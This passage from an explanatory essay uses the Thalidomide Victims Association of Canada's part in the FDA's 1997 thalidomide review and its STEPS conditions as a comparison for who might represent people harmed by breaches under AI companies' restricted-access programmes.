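The people a breach would harm usually have no part in the sale. Thalidomide was unusual because victims of an earlier disaster were alive, organised and willing to speak for possible future victims. Five survivors founded the Thalidomide Victims Association of Canada in December 1987, according to its *Mission & History*. Woodcock records that the association's representatives addressed the FDA's advisory committee in September 1997. A few days later Randolph Warren, the association's head, spoke at the federal workshop.

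Warren did not ask the FDA to refuse approval, because the association feared smuggling and buyers' clubs even more than regulated sale. It wanted thalidomide used only until chemists found related drugs without the terrible side effects. It also wanted a separate application for each new disease, and Warren set out five further conditions.

| What the association asked for in 1997 | What happened |
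|---|---|
| A separate approval for each disease | Doctors could prescribe it for any disease |
| The word "thalidomide" beside any brand name | Celgene's label reads "Thalomid (thalidomide)" |
| Clear warnings for patients | Consent form, written material and a video |
| Certified doctors and pharmacists, with survivors helping to write the training | Registration under STEPS |
| Continued research into alternatives | Two related drugs, which also need restricted distribution |
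| Someone accountable for new victims | No compensation scheme in STEPS |

The Thalidomide Victims Association of Canada did have some influence. PR News' *Controversial Drug Manufacturer Finds Common Ground* describes STEPS as a joint effort of Celgene, the FDA and the association. The association's own page, *Thalidomide Today*, says the group lobbied for changes to the packaging and educational material.

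Thalidomide's return did not come with a ban on off-label use. In September 1997, according to Democracy Now!, victims' groups were warning that doctors would prescribe the drug far too widely. They were right about the scale, since most American patients were soon taking it for cancer, but the feared wave of injured children did not follow. Limiting the drug to approved diseases would have denied it to many myeloma patients whom it helped. At the workshop, James Allen, a physician at the American Medical Association who was giving his personal view, said doctors would see a requirement to write the diagnosis on a prescription as a breach of confidentiality.

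The FDA also heard from the patients' side before it decided. At the same workshop, Nancy Paller described how her son, who had HIV, first took thalidomide smuggled from Brazil, and said that it had improved the last year of his life. Warren supported regulated sale reluctantly. According to The New York Review of Books, he wrote the day after the FDA approved the drug, "We will never accept a world with thalidomide in it."

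AI access programmes seem to have no real counterpart to the association. The people at risk are hospital patients, bank customers and others who rely on software they know nothing about, and no past disaster has brought them together. Governments claim to represent them, and the US government reviews some applications, but it also wants American companies to stay ahead of China. Volunteer software maintainers come closer to filling the role. They asked Anthropic to slow down its reports of flaws, though mainly because of their own workload. Large customers such as banks want to prevent attacks, but they also want access.

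The companies could give such people a formal role, for example by consulting hospitals and consumer groups before changing who can use a tier. That would be harder than it was for thalidomide, because the association's members shared one injury and one cause, while a patient group and a bank might want different rules. Warren's last condition, that "someone must be accountable for dealing with any new victims", is easier to apply. A provider could set aside money for people harmed by an approved user's breach. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have done so.
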